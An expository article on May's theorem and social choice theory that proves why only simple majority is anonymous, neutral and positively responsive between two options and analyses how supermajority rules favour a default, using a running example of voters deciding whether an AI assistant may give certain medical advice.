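# May's theorem and the non-neutrality of supermajority rules

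## Decision rules for two options: the terms needed

May's theorem is a result about votes between two options in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual votes or preferences into collective decisions. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, Kenneth May (1952) proved that simple majority is the only rule for such votes that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets one changed vote break a tie. A rule that requires more than a simple majority, such as two thirds or three quarters, therefore lacks at least one of these properties. Usually it doesn't treat the options alike, because one of them wins whenever the other falls short of the required share. Constitutions and criminal juries work this way, as do some procedures that combine the judgments of many people or AI models.

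### A vote of 60 to 40

Suppose a hundred people vote on whether an AI assistant may do X, such as give a certain kind of medical advice. They have agreed that the assistant may do X only if at least two thirds of them vote yes, which means at least 67 votes. If 60 vote yes and 40 vote no, the assistant may not do X, although most of the voters want to allow it.

A *profile* is a complete list of how each voter voted. A *decision rule* for two options is a function that assigns every possible profile a result: one option, the other, or a tie. If +1 stands for yes and −1 for no, a profile of 100 voters is a string of 100 such numbers, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible profiles. Very many of them contain exactly 60 yes votes but differ in who cast those votes.

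Two consequences of this definition appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The first is that a decision rule is a mapping from votes to results, so differently worded instructions can be the same rule. If a hundred people all vote, "allow X if at least 67 vote yes" and "forbid X if at least 34 vote no" always give the same result. The second is that a rule covers a fixed group and a fixed range of possible votes, and its wording may not settle what happens outside that range. Suppose 30 of the hundred abstain and the rest split 48 to 22. X then has more than two thirds of the votes cast but the support of less than half of the members. "Two thirds" can therefore mean two thirds of the votes cast or two thirds of the members, and these are different rules that agree whenever everybody votes. From here on, everybody votes unless the text mentions abstentions.

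The *threshold* of an option is the number or share of votes it needs to win. In the example, allowing X has a threshold of 67. Forbidding X has an unstated threshold of 34, because 34 noes leave at most 66 yeses. The *margin* is the number of votes for an option minus the number against it. X has a margin of 20. It needed a margin of 34 (67 to 33), and it could have lost with a margin as large as 32 (66 to 34).

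The *default* is the option that wins when the other misses its threshold. Here the default is that the assistant may not do X. A *protected default* is one that people have deliberately given this advantage, perhaps because they think that wrongly allowing X would do more harm than wrongly forbidding it. The *status quo* is the state of affairs that now exists. It often coincides with the default, since people who write rules tend to put the burden on whoever wants a change, but the two can differ. If the assistant has been doing X for a year and its developer now asks the hundred to confirm the permission by a two-thirds vote, the status quo is that the assistant does X, but the default is that it stops. It would have to stop even if the hundred voted 60 to 40 for it to continue.

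Under the same rule, any 34 people can keep X from happening, whatever the other 66 want. This power of fewer than half the voters to stop a result is called a *minority veto*. The supporters of X have no such power, since even 66 of them cannot stop the ban.

A *supermajority rule*, as the term will be used from now on, is a rule of exactly this lopsided kind: one option needs more than a simple majority, and the other wins if it falls short. A *symmetric supermajority rule* sets the same high threshold for both options and returns a tie if neither reaches it. With two thirds as the threshold, the hundred voters would get these results:

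| Votes for X | Simple majority | Supermajority rule | Symmetric supermajority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | X forbidden | X forbidden | X forbidden |
| 40 | X forbidden | X forbidden | tie |
| 50 | tie | X forbidden | tie |
| 60 | X allowed | X forbidden | tie |
| 70 | X allowed | X allowed | X allowed |

The tie at 60 votes in the last column is a *non-trivial tie*, meaning that the rule produces a tie although one option has more votes than the other. Simple majority produces a tie only at 50 to 50. A tie is a formal result and does not determine what the assistant does. When the next user asks for X, the assistant will either do it or not, so if the hundred votes result in a tie, something other than those votes will determine which.

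### Four conditions on a rule

Even small groups have many possible decision rules. If two voters must each say yes or no, there are four possible profiles, and a rule can assign any of three results to each, which makes 3⁴ = 81 rules. Three voters have eight profiles and 6,561 rules. Most of these rules are absurd, and with a hundred voters there are too many to examine one at a time. Social choice theorists therefore list properties that a good rule might have and ask which rules have them.

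*Anonymity* means that the result depends on how many people voted each way and not on who they were. A rule that counts one named member's vote twice is not anonymous, and neither is a dictatorship, where one particular person's vote decides the result. The condition doesn't require secrecy, so a show of hands can be anonymous in this sense. With the hundred voters, an anonymous rule needs to distinguish only 101 cases, one for each possible number of yes votes from 0 to 100.

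Unequal weights break anonymity only when they change some result, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is not quite right when it also lists weighted voting with unequal weights among the rules that break anonymity. Suppose three voters have weights of 3, 2 and 2, and nobody abstains. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the result is always the one that simple majority would give. If a rule is a mapping from votes to results, this rule is simple majority. If the first voter's weight were 5, the rule would break anonymity, because that voter would outweigh the other two together.

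*Neutrality* means that if every vote is reversed, the result is reversed. The two-thirds rule violates neutrality. In the running case, with 60 people for X and 40 against, the rule forbids X. If every vote is reversed, so that 40 people are for X and 60 against, the rule still forbids X. A committee that treats an even split as a defeat for the motion also violates neutrality, though only when the vote is tied.

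Neutrality here is a formal property of a rule, distinct from political neutrality. Suppose the hundred voters may let the assistant recommend a candidate in an election only if two thirds of them agree. They probably chose that rule to be politically even-handed, but it is not neutral. If the members of one party decide by simple majority whether the assistant should praise their party, the rule is neutral, even though the voters are partisan and the assistant's output may be too. A rule that is not neutral is not necessarily defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the presumption of innocence in a jury trial as a case where favouring one option may be justified.

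*Monotonicity* means that extra support for an option never turns the result against it. The usual example of a rule that violates it is inverse majority, under which the option with fewer votes wins. For a more plausible example, suppose a hundred voters allow X if 67 to 99 of them vote yes but forbid it if all 100 do, on the ground that unanimity in so large a group must be a sign of collusion. If 99 voters already supported X, the last voter's switch to yes would defeat it.

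*Positive responsiveness* is monotonicity plus the requirement that, from a tie, a single vote moving towards an option makes that option win. The symmetric two-thirds rule violates this requirement. With 60 votes for X and 40 against, it returns a tie, and if one opponent switches to X, the count of 61 to 39 is still a tie. The extreme case is a rule that requires unanimity for either side to win and otherwise returns a tie, so that even 99 to 1 is a tie.

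The ordinary two-thirds rule, with its default, satisfies positive responsiveness. With a hundred voters it never produces a tie, so the requirement about ties never applies, and an extra yes vote never harms X. The rule is also anonymous. Neutrality is the only one of the four conditions it fails, which is why the debate over supermajority rules is largely about neutrality.

May's own labels were a little different. Hansen's *Kenneth O. May* (2009), a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives them as decisive, egalitarian, neutral and positively responsive. "Egalitarian" means anonymous. "Decisive" means that the rule gives exactly one result for every profile, which may be a tie. The definition of a decision rule above already requires this. Hansen's example of a rule that is not decisive is a majority vote in which the group adopts both options whenever the count is even. Monotonicity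 is part of positive responsiveness and not a separate condition, but a separate word for it is useful because a symmetric supermajority rule is monotonic without being positively responsive.

### May's paper of 1952

Kenneth May (1915–1977) was an American mathematician who took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1946, with a thesis on the mathematical theory of employment, and then taught at Carleton College in Minnesota until 1964. In his first years there he published on mathematical economics, and in 1948 on the probabilities of election results. He later turned to the history of mathematics and, according to MacTutor's *Kenneth Ownsworth May*, is best known for founding the journal *Historia Mathematica*. His paper on majority decision takes up five pages of the October 1952 issue of *Econometrica*.

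May's theorem appeared in 1952, a year after the economist Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility result about combining individual rankings of several options into one collective ranking. Arrow required a procedure to produce a ranking from any combination of individual rankings, follow the voters when they are unanimous, give no one a dictator's power, and compare any two options using only how people rank those two. He proved that no procedure meets all these requirements when there are more than two options.

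The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents an eighteenth-century example in which one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle and there is no best option. Arrow showed that replacing majority voting with another method would not help without giving up one of his conditions.

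Majority preferences can form a cycle only when there are at least three options. With two, Arrow's impossibility result does not apply, and simple majority meets all of his requirements, but so do many other rules, including the two-thirds rule with its default. Arrow's method was to start from desired properties and look for the procedures that have them. May applied this method to two options and found that only simple majority satisfies a short list of conditions. Results of this form, called characterization theorems, have since become standard in social choice theory.

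May's theorem supports majority voting, and May himself pointed out that it can also be used to examine every other rule. Any rule for choosing between two options other than simple majority will fail to give a definite result in some situation, favour some voters, favour one of the options, or fail to respond properly to a change in the votes. One can check any constitution or committee charter against this list to see which applies. The theorem is widely useful, since a great many real decisions are between two options (pass the bill or not, convict or acquit, allow X or forbid it).

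May thought that choices among many options would reduce to choices between pairs, so his theorem about two options would cover every case. Arrow replied, in a passage that Hansen reproduces, that this holds only if the group's preferences never run in a circle. If they do, knowing the winner of each pair among three options does not tell us which of the three to choose. He added that with more than two options many methods satisfy May's conditions, among them plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins. Arrow was right, so the claim that majority rule is the only acceptable rule should be limited to choices between two options.

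The hundred voters face such a choice, and their rule is not neutral. That leaves open how much the lack of neutrality matters. How much harder does a threshold make it for an option to win? And who decides which option must meet the threshold, given that somebody could have asked the same hundred people whether the assistant should refuse to do X?

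## May's theorem and its proof

Each of n voters casts a 1 for X, a −1 against it, or a 0 if they abstain or have no preference. A profile is the list of votes D₁, …, Dₙ, and a decision rule f turns it into 1 (X wins), −1 (X loses) or 0 (a tie). N(1), N(0) and N(−1) are the numbers of voters who cast each vote. Simple majority gives 1 if N(1) > N(−1), −1 if N(1) < N(−1), and 0 if the two are equal. None of the hundred voters in the running example abstained, but the proof needs abstentions because it moves from one profile to the next by changing a vote to an abstention or an abstention to a vote.

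May's theorem is that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. In the notation that Hansen uses, they are:

- *One result for every profile.* For each of the 3ⁿ profiles, f gives exactly one of the results 1, 0 and −1.
- *Anonymity.* If the voters exchange votes among themselves in any way, the result stays the same: f(D₁, …, Dₙ) = f(Dπ(1), …, Dπ(n)) for every permutation π of the voters.
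- *Neutrality.* f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).
- *Positive responsiveness.* If f gives 0 or 1 for some profile, and one voter then raises their vote (from −1 to 0, from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1) while the others stay put, f gives 1 for the new profile.

The last condition mentions only moves towards X. The matching requirement for moves away from X follows from neutrality.

### The proof, with five voters

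Simple majority meets the conditions. It depends only on how many votes each side gets, so it doesn't matter who cast which vote. Reversing every vote swaps N(1) and N(−1) and therefore reverses the result. If a voter changes their vote in favor of X, X's margin rises by one or two, so a tie becomes a win and a win stays a win. Showing that no other rule meets the conditions is harder.

Suppose f is a rule that satisfies May's conditions. With five voters, Ann, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eva, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles. Because f is anonymous, its result depends only on N(1), N(0) and N(−1), the numbers of voters who choose 1, 0 and −1. These numbers can combine in only 21 ways.

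Neutrality and anonymity imply that a vote with equal numbers for and against X must be a tie. Suppose Ann and Ben vote for X, Cleo and Dan vote against it, Eva abstains, and X wins. If everyone reverses their vote, X must lose, by neutrality. But the reversed profile also has two votes for X, two against and one abstention, so X must still win, by anonymity. This is a contradiction, because f gives only one result per profile. The same argument rules out a defeat for X, so the result is a tie. In general, whenever N(1) = N(−1), reversing the votes leaves the counts unchanged, so the result must equal its own negative and is therefore 0.

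Now suppose Eva votes for X instead of abstaining. The vote was tied before her change, so X, now ahead three to two, wins by positive responsiveness. The same argument covers every lead of one, since turning any one supporter of X into an abstainer leaves an even vote. Larger leads follow by induction. Suppose X wins whenever it leads by m, and take a profile in which it leads by m + 1. If one supporter abstains, the lead is m and X wins. When that supporter votes for X again, X still wins by positive responsiveness. For instance, a one-to-one tie with three abstentions becomes a vote of four to one as the abstainers switch to X one at a time.

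If X trails in a profile, reversing every vote gives a profile in which X leads, and so X wins. By neutrality, X loses in the original profile. The rule f therefore agrees with simple majority on all 243 profiles, and the same argument works for any number of voters.

The induction has to start from an even vote. *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) gives an example in which the theorem fails without one. Suppose a hundred people all vote, and their rule covers only unequal splits. An option wins if it leads by more than two votes, and otherwise the result is a tie. At 51 to 49 the vote is a tie, and if one voter switches to the leading option, it wins 52 to 48. If one voter switches the other way, the split is 50 to 50, which the rule does not cover, so positive responsiveness is not violated. The rule is anonymous, neutral and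 positively responsive on the profiles it covers, yet it is not simple majority. Horan and colleagues restore the theorem for this case by requiring the right response when several voters change at once. Their statement of May's theorem contained an error, which they corrected in 2020.

Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, give a shorter proof that assumes less. They require a response only when a voter switches all the way from one option to the other, and their proof needs no abstentions. Suppose X has three votes to Y's two but does not win, so Y wins or ties. If one supporter of X then switches sides, Y must win outright. But this is the original vote with X and Y swapped. Since the option with two votes won or tied there, X must win or tie here, which is a contradiction.

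In *Formalizing May's Theorem*, Li (2022) carried out the proof in Coq, a program that checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. A rule can differ from simple majority in six ways, since it can give either of two wrong results when X leads, when X trails and when the vote is tied. Neutrality reduces these to three, each of which leads to a contradiction. Steps that look trivial on paper took the most work, such as showing that a series of pairwise vote swaps can turn any profile into any other with the same counts.

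### A rule for each broken condition

Hansen shows that none of the four conditions follows from the other three by giving, for each condition, a rule that violates only that one.

The majority rule mentioned earlier, which adopts both options when the vote is tied, violates the condition that a rule give a single result. Whether this is a failure depends on how one represents a tie. Holliday and Pacuit, like Horan and colleagues, define the result as the set of winning options. A tie is then the set containing both options, so the same rule counts as simple majority. Li drops the condition because the definition of a function already includes it. Most recent statements of the theorem therefore have three conditions, where May had four.

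A rule that counts Ann's vote twice breaks anonymity. With Ann and Ben for X, Cleo and Dan against and Eva abstaining, X wins. If Ann and Cleo exchange votes, X loses, although the number of votes on each side has not changed. The rule is still neutral, because reversing all the votes reverses the weighted total. It is also positively responsive, because any vote that moves towards X raises that total.

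Hansen breaks neutrality with a slight variant of the two-thirds rule in the running example. X wins if N(1) is more than twice N(−1), ties if it is exactly twice, and loses otherwise. The two rules always give the same result when a hundred people all vote, because a hundred is not divisible by three. They can differ with 99 voters, since a vote of 66 to 33 is a tie under Hansen's version and a win for X under "at least two thirds".

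An example of a rule that violates positive responsiveness is the one described earlier, under which either side needs unanimity to win and every other vote is a tie.

May followed the theorem with a two-page sequel, *A Note on the Complete Independence of the Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1953). Complete independence, in its usual mathematical sense, is stronger than independence because it requires that for every combination of conditions kept and broken, some rule has exactly that combination. Rules for several of these combinations are easy to find. If Ann alone decides, with a tie when she abstains, the rule is neutral but breaks both anonymity and positive responsiveness. If X wins when everyone supports it and every other vote is a tie, the rule is anonymous but breaks the other two conditions. A two-thirds rule under which Ann votes twice keeps only positive responsiveness.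 A group that knows its rule breaks one condition therefore cannot infer whether it breaks the others.

### How much each condition excludes

With five voters, who may abstain, one can count the rules that survive as the conditions accumulate.

| Conditions imposed | Rules left |
|---|---|
| one result for every profile | 3²⁴³, about 10¹¹⁶ |
| and anonymity | 3²¹ = 10,460,353,203 |
| and neutrality | 3⁹ = 19,683 |
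| and monotonicity | 20 |
| and positive responsiveness | 1 |

Anonymity excludes the largest number of rules, but positive responsiveness, which requires a single vote to break a tie, does the most to single out simple majority. A rule that always declares a tie satisfies anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity, so these conditions never force a rule to pick a winner. Holliday and Pacuit make the same point about their own longer list of conditions, where positive responsiveness gives the others their "bite". The twenty rules in the fourth row are simple majority and nineteen rules that produce a non-trivial tie at one or more profiles. Positive responsiveness serves here only to remove those nineteen.

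When everybody votes, any anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule for two options has a quota above one half. An option wins if it reaches the quota, and the result is a tie if neither does. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) states this result and leaves the proof as an exercise. In a group of a hundred, let q be the smallest number of votes with which option X wins. By monotonicity X also wins with any larger number, and by neutrality the same q applies to the other option. If q were 50 or less, both options would win at 50 to 50, so q is at least 51. There are therefore 51 possible quotas, from 51 (simple majority) to 101 (always a tie), and 67 gives the symmetric two-thirds rule. Abstentions allow more rules, because "two thirds of the votes cast" and "a lead of at least 34 votes" are then no longer equivalent.

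With a hundred voters, 203 rules satisfy anonymity and positive responsiveness if neutrality is not required, and nearly all of them set a higher bar for one option than for the other.

A group that refuses to accept ties can do without positive responsiveness. Grossi shows that when the number of voters is odd and the rule must always name a winner, anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity single out simple majority. With an even number of voters, no anonymous and neutral rule can always name a winner, because an even split must be a tie. So anyone who rejects positive responsiveness but treats all voters equally and all options equally has to accept some non-trivial ties and find another way to act when they occur.

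Some social choice theorists reject positive responsiveness. Krukowski (2023), in *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates*, calls it the controversial member of May's list and quotes Campbell and Kelly, who wrote in 2000 that "it is not at all clear why it should be imposed". The doubt is reasonable, because if a hundred people split 50 to 50 and one of them changes their mind, simple majority turns a tie into a win, and a group might think that one vote in a hundred is too little for that. In defence of the condition, one vote will make the difference between a tie and a win wherever the group puts the boundary. Positive responsiveness puts it at the even split, the only place that doesn't require the group to choose a number.

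Theorists have also looked for replacements, and Krukowski lists six from 1983 to 2019. One is Gerhard Woeginger's reducibility to subsocieties. The vote is repeated with each member left out in turn, and the results are then treated as the votes of a new group. The new group's result must match the original one. If X wins by three votes to two, leaving out each of the three supporters produces a tie, and leaving out each of the two opponents produces a win for X. The new group therefore has three abstentions and two votes for X, so X wins again. A rule under which an option wins if nobody votes against it, and all disputed cases are ties, fails the test. Under that rule, two votes to one is a tie, but the three smaller votes give two ties and a win for X, so X wins the second round. Together with anonymity, neutrality and the requirement that an option wins if it has some votes and the other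 has none, Woeginger's condition leaves only simple majority. Unlike May's theorem, this result assumes that the same rule applies to groups of every size.

Two results from the past year also derive simple majority in other ways. Moss and Pedersen (2026), in *The Measurable Majority*, begin with a list of the blocs of voters that count as "most" of the group. A bloc counts as half if neither it nor the remaining voters are on the list. The list is coherent if, for any series of blocs that each count as half or more, whenever no voter belongs to more than half of the blocs, every bloc counts as exactly half and every voter belongs to exactly half of them. Moss and Pedersen prove that a coherent list that treats all voters alike must be the list of strict majorities. This excludes the symmetric two-thirds rule, for example. Among a hundred voters, that rule makes a bloc of 34 count as half,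 since neither the 34 nor the other 66 can win. If the voters sit in a circle, there are a hundred blocs of 34 neighbours. Every one of these blocs counts as half, yet each voter belongs to only 34 of them, rather than the 50 that coherence requires. Coherence thus takes the place of positive responsiveness, while neutrality is part of the set-up, because a bloc has the same force whichever option it backs.

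The other result derives neutrality instead of assuming it. A decision rule is self-maintaining if a group that uses it would not vote to replace it with another. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) proves that simple majority is the only self-maintaining rule among the anonymous and monotonic ones, provided that members expect everyone to vote independently and with the same probability of favouring a change. Simple majority satisfies the larger side at every profile, so members with identical expectations all see it as their best chance of getting their way and would vote to adopt it in place of any other rule. This holds even if they expect most proposals to be unwelcome. The result assumes that a member who wanted a change and failed to get it is as badly off as one who suffered a change they opposed, which a defender of supermajority rules would deny. If members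 instead judge a new rule by their most pessimistic belief, simple majority is self-maintaining only in a group of three.

### Equal roles in place of anonymity

Many respected procedures violate anonymity, which looks like the least controversial of May's conditions. Suppose voters 1 to 3 live in one county, 4 to 6 in a second and 7 to 9 in a third. Each county elects a representative by simple majority, and the representatives then choose between options A and B by simple majority. If voters 1 to 5 back A and the others back B, A carries two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 exchange votes, B carries two counties and wins, although A still has five of the nine votes.

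*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018), the source of this example, argues that such a rule still treats voters equally because no voter has a special role. It calls a rule equitable if, for any two voters v and w, the whole group can be rearranged so that v takes w's place without changing the result for any set of ballots. In the county system, voters 1 and 2 can swap places, and voters 1 and 4 can do so if their counties swap too. A dictatorship is not equitable, since nobody can take the dictator's place without changing some results. *Some Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Representative Decision on Two Alternatives* (Fine, 1972) gives the exact conditions under which a rule amounts to repeated simple majorities, as the county system does.

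Equitable rules can be neutral and positively responsive and still let small groups decide. Arrange the hundred voters in a ten-by-ten grid, so that each belongs to one row committee and one column committee. If everyone in some row and some column votes for the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, simple majority applies. A row and a column contain 19 people, who can impose their choice on the other 81. Two such coalitions cannot impose opposite results, because every row shares a voter with every column. For n voters, Bartholdi and colleagues prove that rules exist with winning coalitions of only about 2√n, a share of the electorate that approaches zero as n grows.

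They also prove that no winning coalition under an equitable rule can be smaller than √n. Their argument is easiest to follow for voters in a circle, under a rule whose results do not change when everyone moves the same number of seats. Take a winning coalition S and rotate it by k seats. The rotated coalition also wins, so it must share a member with S, since otherwise the two could vote opposite ways and both win. So for every k, S contains two people who sit exactly k seats apart. A coalition of size s has only s² ordered pairs of members, so s² must be at least n. With a hundred voters, a winning coalition must have at least ten members.

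Bartholdi and colleagues then define stronger forms of equity. A rule is 2-equitable if any ordered pair of voters can take the places of any other pair without affecting results. The county system fails this test because two voters from the same county can't replace two from different counties. For almost all sizes of electorate, simple majority is the only neutral, positively responsive rule that is 2-equitable. If the rule must be 6-equitable, this holds for every size. The proof relies on the classification of finite simple groups, which was not available to May. His theorem therefore needs a condition much weaker than full anonymity but stronger than equality between individual voters.

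Another argument for anonymity concerns manipulation. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) reports Kivinen's finding that, among rules satisfying a pairwise form of equity, anonymity is equivalent to several measures of resistance to strategic voting by groups. For those who care about such voting, the defect of the county system would then be more that it gives coordinated groups a chance to manipulate the vote than that it treats someone unequally.

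### More than two options

Political theorists often cite May's theorem as a general argument for majority rule. Robert Dahl, for example, made it the second of his four justifications in *Democracy and Its Critics*. In a footnote in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow objected to May that majority cycles are an obstacle to extending the theorem to larger sets pair by pair. He added that rank-order summation, now usually called the Borda count, also meets May's conditions with three or more options, as plurality voting does. He thought it would not be easy to list all such methods.

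The methods can pick different winners. Suppose the hundred voters choose among allowing X freely (A), allowing it with a warning (B) and forbidding it (C). Forty rank them A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, B, A. A wins on first choices, with 40 votes. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so B wins with 135 points, C gets 85 and A comes last with 80.

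Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, prove that plurality voting is the only method that meets May's conditions when the ballot asks for a single choice. The proof resembles the one for two options. Suppose that B wins with 40 votes for A, 35 for B and 25 for C. By neutrality, A would win if A had 35 votes and B had 40. But five voters switching from A to B would produce those totals, and by positive responsiveness B, which was already winning, would then have to win alone, which contradicts A's win.

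Goodin and List do not recommend single-choice ballots. In the example, 60 of the 100 voters put A last, which a ballot with one cross cannot record. If voters may approve as many options as they like, the same conditions lead to approval voting, where the option with the most approvals wins. Goodin and List also limit their claim to decisions without a legitimate asymmetry between voters or between options, and mention some jury decisions and referendums as possible exceptions.

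When voters rank more than two options, May's conditions need additions to single out one rule, and which rule that is depends on the additions. Horan and colleagues require that removing losing options not change the choice, and they again extend positive responsiveness to several simultaneous changes. On the set of profiles where no voter is indifferent between options and some option beats every other in a pairwise majority vote, the only rule that satisfies all the conditions picks that option. They prove that on most larger sets of profiles, no rule satisfies them all.

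Holliday and Pacuit add two other requirements. A winning option must not lose because a new voter ranks it first, and an option must not lose because of a spoiler. Plurality voting fails the second requirement in the example. B would beat A by 60 to 40 if C were not on the ballot, and it beats C by 75 to 25, but A wins when C runs and loses. With some further technical conditions, their theorem for three options allows only winners under the Minimax method, which picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. If A beats B by 34 votes, B beats C by 40 and C beats A by 26, Minimax picks A.

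Maskin (2024) derives the Borda count in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. His version of Arrow's independence condition lets the group's ranking of two options depend on how many others each voter places between them, as a rough sign of how strongly the voter feels. He also requires that if separate populations produce the same strict ranking, its top option stays on top when they merge. In his example, 45 percent of voters rank three options x, z, y and 55 percent rank them y, x, z. A majority prefers y to x, but the Borda count picks x because the 45 percent place z between x and y, which suggests that they care more. Minimax picks y. Maskin's proof assumes infinitely many voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite groups by adding a condition on small changes in the vote.

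When only two options remain, all these methods except approval voting, which uses a different ballot, become simple majority, so the theorem for two options does not help to choose among them. It also leaves open how a larger question is reduced to two options. Goodin and List remark that real two-option decisions often result from undemocratic agenda-setting. In the warning-label example, if the organiser offers only A and C, voters ban X by 60 votes to 40. If the organiser offers only B and C, they allow X with a warning by 75 to 25.

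## How supermajority rules favour one option

An organiser who offers the hundred voters only A and C influences the result before anyone votes. Whoever sets a two-thirds requirement does too, and the size of their influence is easier to calculate.

### The rule as a required margin

Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, describe every supermajority rule by a single whole number m, the margin that X must reach:

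- f = 1 (X wins) if the margin is at least m
- f = −1 (the default wins) if the margin is less than m

If everybody votes and q of the n voters vote yes, then n − q vote no, and the margin is q − (n − q) = 2q − n. A threshold of q votes corresponds to a required margin of m = 2q − n. A threshold of 67 votes out of 100 gives m = 34. The US Senate needs three fifths of its hundred members to close a debate, so m is 20. When all 100 vote, every margin is even, so m = 33 and m = 34 are the same rule.

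The formula also allows m to be zero or negative. With 100 voters and m = −32, X wins with 34 votes and forbidding it takes 67, so the two-thirds requirement now applies to forbidding X. A positive m favours forbidding X, and a zero or negative m favours allowing it. No value of m is neutral with 100 voters, because the rule has to give an even split to one side. With 101 voters, m = 1 is neutral because it gives simple majority.

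X stays forbidden when the 60 to 40 vote is reversed, because the margins of 20 and −20 are both below the required 34. The same happens at every count from 34 to 66 yes votes. Outside that range, the two-thirds rule agrees with simple majority. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* gives the legislative example of a three-fifths requirement for new spending, under which a majority can block the spending but may be too small to pass it.

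How much this matters depends on how often votes fall inside the band. If all 2¹⁰⁰ profiles are counted equally, about 99.9% of them do, and the two-thirds rule allows X in only about one profile in 2,300. But real voters don't choose at random. If each of the hundred independently has a 60% chance of favouring X, simple majority allows X about 97% of the time and the two-thirds rule about 9%. If the chance is 70%, the two-thirds rule allows X about 78% of the time, and simple majority almost always.

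A supermajority rule in effect gives the default extra votes. A two-thirds rule among 100 people gives the same results as simple majority among 133, if the extra 33 always vote against X. In general, if X needs a margin of at least m votes to win, the default receives m − 1 imaginary votes. *Safe Voting* (2020) proposes a rule that openly adds votes for the status quo, in proportion to the size of the electorate, and then applies simple majority. The added votes are meant to protect real voters against sybils, which are fake identities that one person can create in large numbers. Extra votes equal to a third of the electorate have the same effect as a two-thirds requirement.

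### Who can block which result

Goodin and List measure the favour by the size of the groups that can block a result, whatever everybody else does. Under the two-thirds rule, 34 voters are enough to block permission, but blocking a ban takes 67. In general, any group larger than (n − m)/2 can block the adoption of X, but only a group larger than (n + m − 1)/2 can block its rejection. For a hundred voters, this gives:

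| Votes X needs | m | Voters who can block allowing X | Voters who can block forbidding X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2 | 50 | 51 |
| 60 | 20 | 41 | 60 |
| 67 | 34 | 34 | 67 |
| 75 | 50 | 26 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to 101, so each one-vote reduction in the minority needed to block permission adds one vote to the majority needed to block a ban.

A supermajority rule never gives a tie, so voters who block one result get the other. The 34 who refuse permission get the ban they wanted, whereas 34 supporters of X could not get it permitted. The default can therefore win with little support. In the vote of 60 to 40, the ban wins with 40 votes, although X needed 67. Goodin and List quote a complaint that the political theorist Brian Barry made in 1965: "It would be impossible to get the requisite majority for the status quo, either!"

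### Why no rule has all three properties

Goodin and List prove that no rule can combine neutrality, the absence of non-trivial ties, and a veto for some groups smaller than half the voters, though a rule can have any two of these properties. A rule can therefore give minorities a veto without favouring an option only if it allows non-trivial ties.

Suppose a hundred voters want any 34 of them to be able to block permission for X, and any 34 to be able to block a ban on it. If 34 vote against X and 66 vote for it, the opponents can block permission and the supporters can block a ban. The only remaining outcome is a tie, which is non-trivial because X leads by 32 votes.

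The same construction works for any two veto sizes k₁ (against allowing X) and k₂ (against forbidding it) that add up to less than n. Let k₁ voters oppose X and the rest support it. Both results are vetoed, so there is a tie, which is non-trivial unless k₁ is exactly half of n. In that case, k₂ is less than half of n, and a vote with k₂ supporters and n − k₂ opponents gives a non-trivial tie. A rule without non-trivial ties must therefore satisfy k₁ + k₂ ≥ n.

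If the rule is also neutral, the two veto sizes are equal, since reversing all the votes turns a veto over one result into a veto over the other. Two equal numbers that add up to at least n are each at least n/2. So no group smaller than half can have a veto, and one of the three properties has to go. For a hundred voters and a two-thirds threshold, the options are:

| Rule | Property it gives up | Voters who can block allowing X | Voters who can block forbidding X | Result at 60 to 40 |
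|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | minority veto | 50 | 50 | X allowed |
| Supermajority rule | neutrality | 34 | 67 | X forbidden |
| Symmetric supermajority rule | no non-trivial ties | 34 | 34 | tie |

The proof doesn't assume anonymity, so it still holds if some voters have extra votes. But it concerns a veto held by *any* group of a certain size. A neutral rule without non-trivial ties can still give a veto to a particular minority, either by treating its members specially or because of where they sit. For example, a dictator can block either result alone, and the 19 members of a row and a column in the ten-by-ten grid can do so together. The trilemma therefore doesn't prevent a group from protecting one named minority, but the group must give up anonymity or let results depend on where voters sit. A two-thirds rule does not protect a minority of 20 that finds no allies.

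The trilemma also leads to new derivations of simple majority. Simple majority remains the only possible rule if we replace positive responsiveness in May's theorem with a ban on non-trivial ties. Goodin and List have another version that needs neither anonymity nor monotonicity. Suppose a rule is neutral, has no non-trivial ties, and lets any half of the voters block the adoption of X. If X trails, at least half the voters oppose it, so it cannot win. Non-trivial ties are ruled out, so it loses. By neutrality, it wins whenever it leads. At an even split X cannot win, and by neutrality it cannot lose, so the result is a tie and the rule is simple majority.

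Goodin and List turn the trilemma into a procedure for choosing a rule. A group should first ask whether there is any reason to give a veto to fewer than half its members. If there isn't, it should use simple majority. If there is, it should ask whether there is also a reason for a presumption in favour of one option. They consider a supermajority rule appropriate only if there is such a reason, and otherwise recommend the symmetric rule. They put the burden of justifying the unequal treatment on those who want it. Goodin and List also prove a parallel trilemma for groups trying to find out the truth, in which a demanding standard of proof replaces the minority veto.

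This procedure separates the question of how much support a decision should need from the question of whether one option should need more than the other. Arguments for supermajorities often confuse the two. The view that important decisions should have broad support is a reason for a high threshold, but it applies equally to both options, so it supports the symmetric rule. Someone who wants to require 67 votes for permission but only 34 for a ban needs a further argument for treating permission differently.

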